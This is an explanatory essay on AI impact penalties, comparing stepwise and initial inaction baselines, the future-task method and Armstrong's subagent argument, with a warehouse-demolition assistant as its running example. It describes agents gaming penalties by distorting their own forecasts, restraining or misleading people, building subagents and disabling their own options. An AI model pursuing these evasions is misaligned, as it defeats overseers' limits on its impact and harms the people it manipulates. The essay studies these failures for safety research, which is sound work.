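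A designer could try to charge the AI for the missing 70. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a theorem by Devlin and Kudenko for potentials that change during training. The cancellation still holds if each step uses the old version of the potential for the state the agent leaves and the new version for the state it enters. An equivalent impact penalty would charge the AI the new forecast for the present state minus the old forecast for the previous one. The AI would then be charged the 70 when it corrected its forecast about Dana from 20% to 90%.

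However, the AI would also be penalized for every other unwelcome surprise. If a colleague of Dana's started campaigning for demolition and the forecast rose from 5% to 60%, the AI would receive a penalty of 55 for something it had no part in. It would then have a reason to silence the colleague. Penalizing the difference between two runs of the same forecast protects the colleague but leaves forecasting errors unpenalized.

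The size of the loss depends on how well the model forecasts people's behavior and on whose model it is. In most designs, the agent's own model produces the forecast. Naiff and Goel point out that the agent then has an incentive to alter its model so that it "believes" its impact is low. They consider this incentive stronger than the familiar incentive to tamper with rewards, because a distorted model would let the agent pursue its goals in the real world as well as improve its score. They also found very little research on the problem. In Dana's case, the model could become distorted without deliberate tampering. If training rewards an AI for good memos and penalizes it for forecast harm, a model that slightly underestimates the harm managers will cause will score better than an accurate one. Using a separate model that the AI's reward can't influence would remove that pressure, but the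 forecasts would still contain ordinary errors.

### When silence changes what people do

In both forecasts, the AI does nothing from the next step on. In practice it almost never stops acting, and people may notice the difference. Suppose Dana hears from the AI every day. If the AI sends a memo about demolition and keeps up its usual messages, Dana will sign 90% of the time, but if it goes silent after the memo, the chance drops to 30% because Dana would find the silence strange and hesitate.

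With a correct model, the AI is now charged 25 for the memo at step 0. At step 1 it sends a routine note about parking spaces. Compared with silence, the note raises the chance of a signature from 30% to 90%, so the AI is charged 60 for it. The total is still 85, as the derivation requires, but most of it is for the parking note. The AI learns that routine messages incur large charges, and a designer who looks at them will probably take the 60 for a mistake and exempt such notes. If that happens, the AI can raise the chance of a signature to 90% for a charge of 25.

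The model's forecast of what Dana does when the AI falls silent is also unlikely to be correct, because it can't draw on much experience if the AI never falls silent. Stuart Armstrong's 2020 post *(In)action rollouts* develops a more adversarial version, in which the other actor is a subagent built to exploit the forecast. The subagent behaves well in any world where the agent follows the forecast policy, but almost nothing restrains it once it can tell that the agent is doing something else. The agent could tip it off with a small signal, incurring very little penalty.

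### What the agent does in the forecast

Assuming that the agent idles is simple, but it is a strange assumption for some jobs. If coffee is spilled in a car on a winding road, a one-step comparison might register the spill before the car crashes. A longer rollout does worse because the car crashes whether or not the coffee was spilled, which can hide the effect of the spill.

The same thing can happen at the warehouse. Suppose the AI also monitors the sprinklers, and that without it there is an 80% chance that fire destroys the building if nobody has demolished it first. The forecast damage is $90 + 0.1 \times 80 = 98$ with the memo and $5 + 0.95 \times 80 = 81$ without it. The penalty for the memo is therefore 17 instead of 85, even though the AI intends to keep monitoring the sprinklers. A penalty with refunds would recover the difference, because after sending the memo the AI would get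 a smaller refund for guarding a building that will probably be demolished. The published measures give no such refunds, so they don't recover it.

Lindner and colleagues describe the opposite error. An agent that jumps has to land, but in the forecast it does nothing after leaving the ground, so it is penalized for a fall it intends to avoid. Similarly, an assistant that sends Dana the case for demolition on Monday and the case against it on Tuesday would be penalized on Monday as if it would never send the second memo.

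Turner saw this behaviour in 2018, in a gridworld where a dog walks back and forth across the agent's route. The agent waited until near the end of its plan before crossing, since stopping halfway would have left it in the dog's path. Turner regarded this partly as an advantage. People may want to interrupt an agent, and one that is penalised for what would happen if it stopped after each step prefers plans that they can safely interrupt.

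Several researchers have proposed replacing idling with a more realistic default. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that the car's default should be to follow the road, but found it hard to define such a default without reference to the task. In a discussion under Krakovna's post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy that represents what would normally happen, and using it as the default in every state. For the warehouse, this might be a policy that answers routine mail and watches the sprinklers but never proposes anything. The forecast would then no longer include the fire, or Dana noticing that the assistant had gone silent. But someone would still have to decide what counts as normal, and if the assistant's normal work included writing persuasive memos, its default would include persuasion.

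Lindner and colleagues argue that the run beginning with the action should continue with the agent's current policy, meaning what it would actually do next, while the baseline run keeps idling. This solves the jump, because the forecast now includes the agent's landing. But it leads to double counting if the penalty applies at every step. Suppose the AI plans to send the memo at step 5 and does routine work until then. At each step from 0 to 5, the run with the AI's plan contains the demolition and the idle run doesn't, so the AI is penalized 85 six times, for a total of 510.

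Using the current policy in both runs would instead make the charge too small. If the AI idles at step 5 and then resumes its policy, it sends the memo at step 6. The demolition then happens in both runs, only a step apart, so the charge is close to zero. The one-step comparison in the shutdown test had the same problem, since the agent could idle for a moment and disable the switch immediately afterwards.

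The double counting disappears if the AI is penalized once for a whole plan. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses a policy for the next $\tau$ steps and compares it with idling for the same period. They observe that this amounts to an initial inaction baseline that resets with each plan. The agent then has a reason to undo its own effects within the period, and it still isn't penalized for anything that happens after the period ends. They think this may be an acceptable compromise, because people often want short-term undoing, as when a robot closes a door behind it. They are more worried about undoing changes from long ago, since other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. If Dana has rented a second warehouse because of the memo, retracting it late could do more harm than good.

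Krakovna's 2020 post also suggests applying the penalty once, at the very start, by comparing the agent's policy with idling. In the discussion under the post, Krakovna explained that one could pick a random number of steps, run both policies for that long and compare the results. This requires a model of the environment that can predict the outcome of any action the agent might take, whereas inaction rollouts need only a model that predicts what happens when the agent idles. The method is also circular, because the penalty depends on the policy while the agent is still adjusting the policy to the penalty. Every improvement in the AI's memos would change the penalty for all the earlier ones.

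### Restraining people in advance

A rollout partly brings back the incentive to restrain people. When the AI cures the patients from the earlier example, the forecast includes the trees they will cut down and the things they will break, and the AI is penalized for all of it in advance. Once they are cured, the AI still has no reason to confine them.

In a 2018 discussion with Turner, Krakovna distinguished two kinds of clinginess. The first occurs after an action, when an agent tries to stop people from responding to what it has already done. The stepwise baseline removes this kind. The second occurs before an action and remains, because an agent penalized for the reactions it forecasts will prefer actions to which people react less. Krakovna thought this was a good property on the whole. The same penalty discourages an agent from causing damage indirectly through a chain of events.

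Turner agreed that it would be a good property in the hands of a reasonable person, but worried that an AI might look for the most effective way to reduce people's reactions, which might be to constrain them as hard as possible before acting. Turner thought the danger was smaller if the agent was indifferent to the specific details of the world, but still saw a need for an additional safeguard.

The warehouse example shows how both of them could be right. Suppose the AI earns its reward by delivering a memo on the warehouse, and the measure counts only damage to the building. The AI can reduce its charge from 85 to 10 by writing a more balanced memo that raises the chance of a signature only to 15%. Krakovna had this in mind. The AI can also begin by taking away Dana's authority to sign contracts. That lowers the expected damage from 5 to 0, for which the AI is charged nothing if the measure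 penalizes only losses and 5 if it penalizes changes in both directions. The AI can then send as persuasive a memo as it likes without further charge, because Dana can't act on it.

Which of these the AI prefers depends on how heavily the deviation measure penalizes Dana's loss of authority. A measure of damage to buildings gives it almost no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility are based on the AI's own options, so Dana's authority affects them only as far as the AI could have used it. To give the balanced memo the lower penalty in general, a designer would have to add a penalty for restricting people, large enough to outweigh whatever penalty the AI avoids by restricting them.

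Turner's safeguard, intent verification, instead puts a prohibitive penalty on any action that doesn't improve the agent's prospects at its own task compared with idling. Removing Dana's authority doesn't help the AI deliver a memo, so the test would block that action. Turner acknowledged that this works only if the agent acts in small steps. An AI that could reorganize the approval process and send the memo as a single action would pass. An AI would also pass if removing Dana's authority helped with its task, for instance because memos went out faster once Dana no longer had to approve them.

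## The view that the comparison should be with a world where the AI never acted

An agent that has set a delayed effect in motion can often still prevent it. A forecast lets the stepwise baseline penalize the agent for the effect at the start, but the baseline then gives the agent no reason to prevent it. Krakovna, whose experiments had helped popularize the stepwise baseline, gave it up in 2020 for this reason. She proposed returning to the initial inaction baseline and addressing that baseline's faults in other ways.

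### The open door

The main example comes from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent in a house must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent's penalty uses the stepwise baseline with an inaction rollout.

In the house, the agent compares opening the door and then idling with idling from the beginning. The vase breaks in the first case but survives in the second, because the door stays shut. The agent therefore incurs the penalty for a broken vase as soon as it opens the door.

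Outside the open door, the agent can walk on to the store or close the door first. If it idled here, the wind would break the vase, so the broken vase is now the default. Walking on has the same result, so it adds no penalty. Closing the door would save the vase, but that takes time and doesn't cancel any earlier penalty. If the measure counts changes in both directions, the agent is also penalized a second time, because an intact vase now differs from the default. So the agent walks on to the store, and the wind breaks the vase.

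The initial inaction baseline always compares outcomes with a world where the agent never left the house and the door never opened. The vase is intact in that world, so a broken vase counts as a difference, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

The penalty for opening the door would still be useful if there were another way out, because the agent would then prefer the other route. Here the task requires opening the door, so the agent is penalized whatever it does next. Lindner and colleagues' proposal to forecast with the agent's actual plan would help only partly. An agent that planned to close the door would not be penalized for opening it, but once outside it would have no reason to keep to the plan.

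In Krakovna's second example, an agent earns a reward for driving to the far end of a straight road. Once it accelerates, the car keeps rolling at a constant speed toward a pedestrian who is crossing at a red light. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent is penalized for hitting the pedestrian as soon as it accelerates. After that, the car runs the light by default, so running it adds no penalty, while braking may add one. Under the initial inaction baseline, the car never moved and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent does better to stop and then drive on.

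Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, had devised a similar case, in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant and should then clean up its pollution. Krakovna agreed that the two cases were equivalent. In all of these cases, the agent has to undo part of what it did to do its job well.

### Calling off the demolition

Suppose Dana has read the memo and signed, which makes the demolition certain and raises the expected damage to 100. The AI can still call it off by getting the contractor to release Dana, which would bring the damage down to 0. With a perfect forecast, the AI has already paid 85 for the memo. Under the stepwise baseline, the price of the release depends on how the measure treats improvements:

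| Measure | Charge for the memo | Charge for the release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Changes in both directions | 85 | 100 | 185 |
| Signed, with refunds | 85 | −100 | −15 |

The first measure gives the AI no reason to make the effort, and the second gives it a strong reason to let the building fall. Only the signed measure rewards the release, but the reward is the same whoever caused the harm. If the AI had done nothing until then and a colleague had talked Dana into signing, the AI would still gain 100 by overriding them both.

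The total of −15 already includes a little of this. Dana signs in nine cases out of ten, so an AI that always arranges a release loses 85 and then gains an average of 90. The extra 5 is a reward for removing the chance that Dana would have signed without any memo.

The initial inaction baseline distinguishes harm the AI caused from harm someone else caused. In the world without the AI, the expected damage is 5. The actual world is worse by 95 if the building falls and no worse if the AI arranges the release, so the AI has a reason to undo what it did. If the colleague persuaded Dana, the demolition also happens in the world without the AI. Stopping it does not change the penalty if the measure counts only losses, and adds 100 to the penalty if the measure counts changes in both directions.

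A designer can also combine this baseline with refunds, using the distance penalty that Griffin, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022). Suppose the distance is the amount by which the forecast damage exceeds the 5 expected without the AI. The AI then receives a penalty of 85 for the memo and another 10 when Dana signs, and the release refunds all 95. The AI gets no refund for stopping the colleague's demolition, because that demolition never increased the distance. A weakness of this method is that temporary harm also cancels out. If the memo closed the warehouse for a month and the warehouse then reopened, the total penalty would be zero.

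### Observing what Dana did

For an AI that influences people, the initial inaction baseline has a practical advantage over forecasting. A rollout has to predict human behavior both with the memo and without it. The initial inaction baseline requires an estimate only for the world without the AI, because the penalty uses what actually happens to the building after Dana reads the memo. If someone wrongly puts the chance of a signature without the AI at 20%, the penalty for the demolition drops from 95 to 80. With a rollout, the same wrong guess about Dana's reaction to the memo left 70 unpenalized.

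The AI still has to forecast Dana's reaction when it decides whether to send the memo. But if it underestimates its own persuasiveness, it later receives an unexpected penalty, and training can correct the mistake. The AI still has an incentive to overestimate how much harm people would have done anyway. If it controlled that estimate, it could put the chance that Dana would have signed without it at 90%.

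It also doesn't matter who carries out the harm, as long as the measure is based on the warehouse itself. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* finds that, for such measures, creating a subagent changes nothing under the initial inaction baseline.

The advantage depends on someone still measuring impact when the warehouse falls. If the AI's episode ends once it has sent the memo, the warehouse is still standing and the comparison shows almost no difference. The designer must then add a forecast at the end of the episode, which brings back the forecasting errors. Many assistants work in short conversations, so the advantage would be small for them unless someone connected later events to the conversations that caused them.

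### The future-task method

Krakovna's 2020 paper also builds a new measure on this baseline. It starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. Breaking a vase matters because someone may want to put flowers in it. Nothing the agent did to a room would matter if nobody were ever going to use the room again.

The method therefore gives the agent a bonus for remaining able to do possible future tasks. Each future task $i$ consists of reaching one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that goal from state $s$, the value of the task is

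$$V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big],$$

so a goal that takes longer to reach is worth less and an unreachable one is worth nothing. The agent's bonus in state $s$ depends on the average of these values:

$$B(s) = \frac{\beta\, D(s)}{|S|} \sum_{i} V_i(s).$$

$|S|$ is again the number of states, and $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter relative to the present one. $D$ is 1 if the present task has just ended and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. This treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance at each step that the present task ends and a new one begins.

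In this simple form, the bonus leads to interference. In a world with two states, for example, idling moves the agent permanently from the first state to the second. The agent can also choose to stay in the first state, which keeps both reachable. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it prefers to stay unless the second state is at least 100 times as likely as the first to be the future goal. Similarly, an agent in the sushi restaurant would take the dish from the customer, because some future task might need it.

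To prevent this, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that has idled since the start. For each future task, the real agent starts from the actual state, and the reference agent starts from the state that idling would have produced. Whichever reaches the goal first waits there, and the real agent earns the bonus only when both have arrived. In a deterministic environment, if the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the task is worth $\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$. The sushi has been eaten in the reference agent's world, so the reference agent can never reach a goal that requires it, and the real agent earns no bonus for saving the dish.

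The paper defines interference as any departure from the default for a purpose other than the present task. It tests for this by removing the task reward. If the agent can then do better than idling, it has an incentive to interfere. In a deterministic world, the method passes this test, and the proof is short. Since $\max(n, n')$ is never smaller than $n'$,

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} \le \gamma^{n'}.$$

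The right-hand side is what the agent would earn by idling, because it would then be in the same state as the reference agent. No other behavior can earn more at any step, so idling is optimal. In such a world the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline. Krakovna found it reassuring that a derivation from future tasks produced a formula she had already chosen by intuition.

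The result applies only to an agent without a task. In the AXRP interview, Filan pointed out that the definition doesn't rank the courses of action that are worse than idling, which are the ones an agent with a task has to choose among. Krakovna agreed that the definition was incomplete. For Dana, the result means that an AI with no task would leave the warehouse alone, but it doesn't determine which memo an AI would send if it had to send one.

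### The 2020 gridworld results

The researchers tested the method on the sushi belt, the box and three other small grids. One has a vase on the shortest path. In the other two, the agent collects two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in its way, and can save time by pushing the boxes to places where it can't retrieve them. The agents used Q-learning and a sample of 10 future tasks. For each agent, the researchers chose the largest $\beta$ that still let it complete its task.

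They compared the method with no bonus at all and with a bonus for being able to return to the starting state. An exact version of the method ran out of memory on the largest grid, so they also trained a small neural network to estimate the values. The numbers are average counts of interference on the sushi belt and of side effects elsewhere, over the last 1,000 episodes:

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
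|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, reference agent, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reference agent removed the interference without increasing the side effects. The bonus for returning to the start failed wherever the task required an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin, because the agent then lost the bonus whatever it did with the boxes. The network version was less reliable, and with three coins it still misplaced one box on average.

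These experiments didn't compare the initial baseline with the stepwise one, and none of the grids contained an open door, so the case against the stepwise baseline rests on the argument from the door example. The argument is sound for that example, and anyone can check it by following the penalties through a few states. The researchers also left out the conveyor belt with the vase, where the initial inaction baseline had mostly failed in the earlier comparison, and discussed it only in an appendix.

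### Chance events in the default

The no-interference result fails when the world involves chance. The paper's example is a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let this happen in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. To do both, it needs to know which case it is in, so an average over the two isn't enough.

Dana's 5% chance of signing without the memo raises the same difficulty. Imagine 100 managers in Dana's position who all receive the memo. Ninety sign, 85 of them because of the memo and five who would have signed anyway. Ideally, the AI would be penalized 100 for each of the 85 and nothing for the five, a total of 8,500. If it instead compares each demolition with the average damage of 5 without the memo, its penalty is 95 in all 90 cases, a total of 8,550. The totals almost agree, but in five cases the AI is penalized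 for a demolition it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to stop a manager from carrying out their own decision.

The paper's solution is to fix the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events. The designer can then replay the same events with the agent idling. Krakovna considered this unsatisfying because the real world has no seed to fix. For example, nobody can rerun Dana's week without the memo.

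An exact replay would also make the AI responsible for accidents. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. In an exact replay where the AI never acted, Bob wins, so the AI is penalized for the whole difference between the two outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that the breakfast shouldn't count as high impact, since any number of small events could have swung the same election, so they prefer to compare probabilities.

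So averaging protects the AI from blame for the apricots, but the AI needs an exact comparison to avoid interfering. The average is good enough for deciding whether to send the memo, since the memo raises the expected damage by 85 under either method. The exact comparison matters later, when the AI decides whether to cancel a contract that Dana may have wanted all along.

### Undoing the task itself

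An agent that has a reason to close the door may also have a reason to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna distinguishes the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task. The agent opened the door only to reach the store, so it should close the door afterward. Keeping the vase from breaking was the purpose of the task, so the agent should not undo that. The initial inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

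Deviation measures that treat changes in either direction alike make the problem worse. As *Worrying about the Vase* points out, they penalize an agent as much for saving a vase as for breaking one. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a more alarming case, in which an AI cures cancer and then ensures that as many people die each year as would have died without the cure.

Krakovna proposes changing the task reward so that the agent gets a reward at every step the vase is intact. The reward then specifies what the agent should achieve, while the penalty covers what it should leave alone. This works only if the reward per step exceeds the penalty per step for keeping the vase.

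Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A completed task can have bad side effects of its own. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it ignore them.
- Some tasks have no finished state, because the agent collects its reward bit by bit along the way.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

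The first objection applies to Dana's case. Suppose the AI's task is to help Dana reach a decision about the warehouse, and the designer rewards it for every day the decision stands. The AI then has a reason to defend the demolition, even if the penalty would otherwise have led it to call the demolition off.

Filan also said in the interview that the point of a cancer cure, or of an invention like the internet, is everything people do with it afterwards, and that nobody can list all of that in a reward function. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and thought the solution might require information about human preferences.

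Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to decide which effects the agent may undo. The agent would have to leave the consequences of reaching the goal in place but could undo everything else. This works for the door and the vase, but it works poorly for the memo. If the task was to advise Dana, then Dana's decision follows from completing it, and the AI must not undo the demolition. Arbital describes the same weakness in any rule that exempts the consequences of a completed task. An AI told to paint all cars pink could use self-replicating nanomachines as paint, and their further spread would be exempt.

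### Steering people back

The initial inaction baseline also gives the AI a reason to undo its influence on people's minds. In an extreme case from Arbital, an AI edits its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had stayed idle.

An AI office assistant could do something similar with ordinary messages. Suppose it correctly tells Dana that the warehouse roof is unsafe, and Dana moves the staff out. Without the AI, the staff would still be working there. If the measure counts changes in both directions, it penalizes the AI for this difference every day. The AI can end the penalty by convincing Dana that the roof is safe, so that she moves the staff back.

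Krakovna answered the worry about confining people by saying that confinement is itself a large change. That doesn't help here, because talking Dana out of a true belief brings Dana's beliefs, the staff and the building all closer to the world without the AI, so no measure of distance from that world will count it as harm. A measure that counts only losses does better, provided it counts the move as an improvement. Otherwise the designer has to reward the AI for keeping Dana well informed, which again means listing the benefits in advance.

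Naiff and Goel object that the initial inaction baseline requires late reversals however much harm they cause. This objection is too strong if the impact measure is broad. If the AI cancels the demolition after Dana has leased another site, the unused lease is also a departure from the world without the AI, so the measure penalizes the AI for it. The objection holds for harm the measure leaves out, such as the damage to Dana's reputation with the contractor.

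### What people would do without the AI

People would probably replace an AI that did nothing, so the default can include the replacement's work. If the replacement at Dana's company would have written much the same memo, demolition already has a 90% chance in the default, and the AI receives almost no penalty for its own memo.

Arbital credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this also works with two AIs. If each would take over the whole job when the other failed, each can conclude that its own work makes almost no difference. An AI could build such a backup itself. The backup would seem harmless at first, since the two together do only what one would have done alone, but from then on each could discount its own work because the other would do it anyway.

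Armstrong and Levinstein tried to make the default a world that could really occur. In their proposal, the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The default is the world in which the gas blocks the signal. They also suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box so that nobody can see whether it is running, because people might otherwise react to its mere presence. They acknowledge that if the signal failed, people would probably try again, and they suggest designing the AI to ignore that possibility.

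That change removes the replacement's memo from the default. But the default is then a world in which the company buys an assistant, finds that it doesn't work and does nothing about it. Nobody has observed such a company, so there is little evidence for estimating what Dana would do there. A designer could instead observe managers who never had an assistant, but their situation is slightly different, since they may have hired a consultant. The sealed box doesn't suit this case at all, because Dana has to know about an assistant to take its advice.

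The comparison also becomes less useful over time. Krakovna said in the AXRP interview that if an agent acts continuously, the world in which it never acted diverges further and further from the actual one. After five years without the AI, Dana's company might have different staff, different buildings and a different manager. The penalty for today's memo would then depend on guesses about all of them.

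The initial inaction baseline avoids one problem of idling. A self-driving car that has idled since the start is still in the garage, so the default doesn't include a crash on the winding road. Lindner and colleagues point out that this doesn't help if the agent takes over from a human driver at full speed. The car is then already moving when the comparison begins.

### Restarting the default

Krakovna suggested a compromise in which the default restarts whenever the agent completes part of its task. Between restarts, the default works like the initial inaction baseline. When the agent takes the vase off the belt and collects its reward, the rescued vase becomes part of the default, so the agent has no reason to put it back. In the door example, the only reward comes at the store, so the closed door remains the default for the whole walk and the agent closes the door behind it. But Krakovna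 called the idea ad hoc.

The compromise requires rewards to be rare. If the agent got a small reward for every step towards the store, the default would restart at every step and become the stepwise baseline again. In the warehouse example, even a single reward causes trouble, because the AI probably gets it for delivering the memo, before Dana has signed anything. The default then restarts with the memo already in it, so the AI receives no penalty for the signature or the demolition. The designer can add a forecast at each restart, but then the AI is penalized for the demolition in advance and has no reason to call it off later. For an assistant that influences people, the restart would have to wait until they had acted on its advice.

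The comparison can instead restart after a fixed time, using a limited window like the one over which Naiff and Goel compare a whole plan with idling. A window of one step gives the stepwise baseline, and a window that covers the agent's entire time in operation gives the initial inaction baseline.

A 30-day window would give the AI time to correct the memo, withdraw it or get Dana released from the contract. After that, the contract would become part of the default, and the AI would have no reason to disturb whatever people had built on it. The right length therefore depends on how quickly others come to rely on the change. People may rely on a demolition within days, while a false belief about old warehouses may be worth correcting years later, so no single window suits both.

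## The view that an agent can escape any penalty tied to its own options

Relative reachability and attainable utility penalties are based on what the agent itself could still reach or achieve. A forecast changes when the agent is penalized, and a different default changes what it is penalized for, but neither changes that underlying quantity. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, argues that an agent can get around such a penalty by having a subagent do the work. A subagent is another actor that the agent creates or sets in motion, and that then acts by itself.

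The stepwise baseline never penalizes an agent for idling, so an agent with a working subagent can idle for the rest of the episode without penalty, whatever the subagent does. Only the penalties for getting the subagent working can deter the agent, so the argument depends on how large those penalties are.

### The two-button gridworld

Armstrong's example is a small grid with a blue button and a red one. The agent's task is to get a robot onto the blue button. An auxiliary goal gives 1 point the first time any robot steps on the red button, and the penalty depends on how well the agent could pursue that goal. The red button stands for a kind of power that the designers don't want the agent to gain. The agent can also assemble a second robot from parts lying nearby.

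If the agent is $n$ moves from the red button, its best option is to walk straight there, so the auxiliary goal is worth $\gamma^n$ to it. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and a distance of eight moves, that is 0.43. One step towards the button raises the value to 0.48, and the agent incurs a penalty for the difference. Assembling the second robot doesn't change the distance, so the value stays at 0.43 and the agent incurs no penalty.

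The value also stays the same once the second robot starts moving, as long as that robot doesn't block the agent or press the red button. The second robot can even be one move from pressing the button without changing the value, because the measure depends only on what would happen if the agent changed its plans, and the agent is still eight moves away.

Armstrong calls measures of this kind indexical, because they refer to a particular agent. A plainer term is agent-relative. An agent-neutral measure describes the world without mentioning the agent. For example, Armstrong's earlier proposal, "twenty billion questions", penalizes changes in the expected values of a very long list of facts about the world.

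### Charging for the subagent in advance

In the discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna objected that a fair test should include an inaction rollout, in which the second robot keeps moving while the agent idles. If the robot later does something that an auxiliary goal rewards, the two forecasts differ and the agent incurs a penalty when it creates the robot.

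Krakovna therefore suggested choosing goals that any subagent is bound to affect, such as one that rewards any state other than the starting state. This works in a gridworld where nothing else moves. In an office, the state changes whether or not the AI does anything, so that goal would be met in both forecasts and the difference between them would disappear.

Armstrong replied that a penalty for creating the subagent is not enough unless it exceeds what the agent would incur by doing the task itself, and the agent incurs the subagent penalty only once. Krakovna agreed that this could make a subagent worthwhile and gave the example of the car on the winding road. With rollouts, the penalty compares every turn of the wheel with a crash, so an agent that drives is penalized repeatedly for staying on the road. It would avoid all of those penalties if it had a subagent drive instead.

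### From having power to using it

Under the initial inaction baseline, idling isn't enough to bring the penalty to zero. In Armstrong's grid, the red button would be worth 0.43 to the agent if it had never acted. A short corridor to the blue button passes beside the red one, where the value would be 0.9, which is 0.47 above the baseline. A longer corridor stays at least eight moves away from the red button. If the measure penalizes only gains and the penalty is weighted heavily, the agent takes the longer corridor. The second robot can take the short one, since its position doesn't change the agent's distance from the red button.

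The agent would still be penalized if the short corridor ran across the red button, because the second robot would press it on the way through. The agent could then collect the auxiliary point just by waiting, so the value would rise as the robot approached. The penalty now deters only pressing the button, and no longer deters being able to press it. A subagent can therefore gain any amount of power, provided it doesn't use that power on anything the auxiliary goals reward.

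To escape a penalty on gains in its own ability, the agent also has to give up control of the second robot. If that robot obeyed shouted orders, the agent could have the red button pressed within a move, and the measure would count that as the agent's own ability. Under a penalty on losses, the agent has to keep control instead. In another version of the grid there is only one pair of legs, and an agent that gives them away can no longer reach the red button itself. It is penalized for that loss unless the second robot still takes orders.

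Armstrong's results for the two baselines, leaving out rollouts, are these:

| Measure | Can a subagent defeat it under stepwise inaction? | Under initial inaction? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-neutral | Yes | No |
| Agent-relative, losses only | Yes | No |
| Agent-relative, gains only | Yes | Mostly |

In *Subagents and impact measures*, a short summary of the results, Armstrong judged that subagents undermine attainable utility much more than relative reachability. A subagent largely removes the limit that attainable utility was supposed to place on an agent's power, but relative reachability still keeps options open, as intended, under the initial baseline.

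Armstrong's evidence is proofs and worked examples rather than trained agents. With many auxiliary goals, a subagent would have to satisfy many conditions at once. Armstrong expected a very capable agent to manage this, and pointed out that the penalty only has to be lower than it would be for doing the work directly.

### Paying to have fewer options

An agent can use the same gap without a second robot. In the two-button grid, it could disable its ability to turn while walking. It could then go straight past the red button without being able to reach it, so a penalty on gains would stay at zero.

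An agent with this penalty benefits from losing an option, whereas an ordinary reward maximizer never does because it can simply leave the option unused. If the penalty has a weight of 10, a single step beside the red button incurs a penalty of 4.7 points, and the agent would give up almost that much reward to disable its own steering first. Armstrong calls this time inconsistency, since the agent has an incentive to restrict its later choices.

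Resetting the default at every step is not the cause. Armstrong traced the problem to the way these measures look for the best the agent could do. If $A$ is the set of actions open to the agent, the penalty has the form

$$f(A, s_t, s'_t),$$

and the agent can lower it by removing actions from $A$. If the measure doesn't depend on $A$, the penalty is a function of states alone. It then works like any other reward, and the agent gains nothing by shrinking $A$.

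Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, replied that the restriction should be treated as part of the state, so a robot with disabled steering is in a different state from one with working steering. The agent then has one fixed reward function and pursues it consistently, but that function unintentionally rewards it for being restricted. Armstrong made the same point in a follow-up. The two descriptions are equivalent, so an agent can be described as time-consistent and still disable its own steering.

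This also explains how Turner could prove in 2018 that an earlier version of attainable utility was consistent, meaning that a given plan gets the same score whenever the agent evaluates it. A plan that begins by disabling the steering gets the same good score each time.

Armstrong later told Turner that self-restriction was the fundamental problem and that subagents were only its clearest case. Turner basically agreed, but wondered whether some design could remove the incentive. The problem had survived several revisions, which Turner took as weak evidence that it was harder than the others. The evidence was weak because earlier objections that had looked fatal had turned out to be fixable.

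### How far a persuaded person resembles a subagent

Armstrong's argument is about machines that an agent builds. It extends only partly to people whom the agent persuades.

Like a subagent, Dana keeps acting after the AI stops. She doesn't take orders from the AI, so it has no control over her to give up. Whether the penalty misses her depends on what she does next.

Suppose attainable utility has two auxiliary goals. The first gives 1 point if the warehouse is eventually gone, and the second gives 1 point if it stays up. The forecast runs past the demolition date, without discounting. With the memo, the warehouse is gone in 90% of cases. Without it, the warehouse is gone in 5% of cases, but the AI could still send the memo and raise that to 90%. Its ability to get rid of the warehouse is therefore 0.90 either way, so the first goal adds nothing to the penalty. Its ability to keep the warehouse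 standing falls from 0.95 to 0.10, a change of 0.85 on the second goal.

So a forecast can detect the effect of the demolition memo if some auxiliary goal depends on the warehouse. It is harder to detect the effect of a memo that gives Dana power without destroying anything, such as one that persuades her to seek authority over all the company's buildings. If the AI could still talk Dana into almost anything, her new authority would add to what the AI could achieve, and the measure would count it. But if the memo has made Dana a firm believer in demolition who no longer listens to advice, the AI has gained very little ability of its own, so the measure is weakest when the persuasion is most lasting.

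In other respects, a person makes a poor subagent. Armstrong's robots do exactly what their builder intends, so they can hold the agent's measured abilities constant. Dana refuses one time in ten, and she may also do something the AI didn't expect. An AI that works through people would therefore find it hard to keep its penalty at exactly zero.

An agent that builds a robot has to gather parts and assemble them, and a designer can penalize those steps or watch for them. But people already exist, so the AI can reach Dana with one memo, and sending it looks no different from ordinary work.

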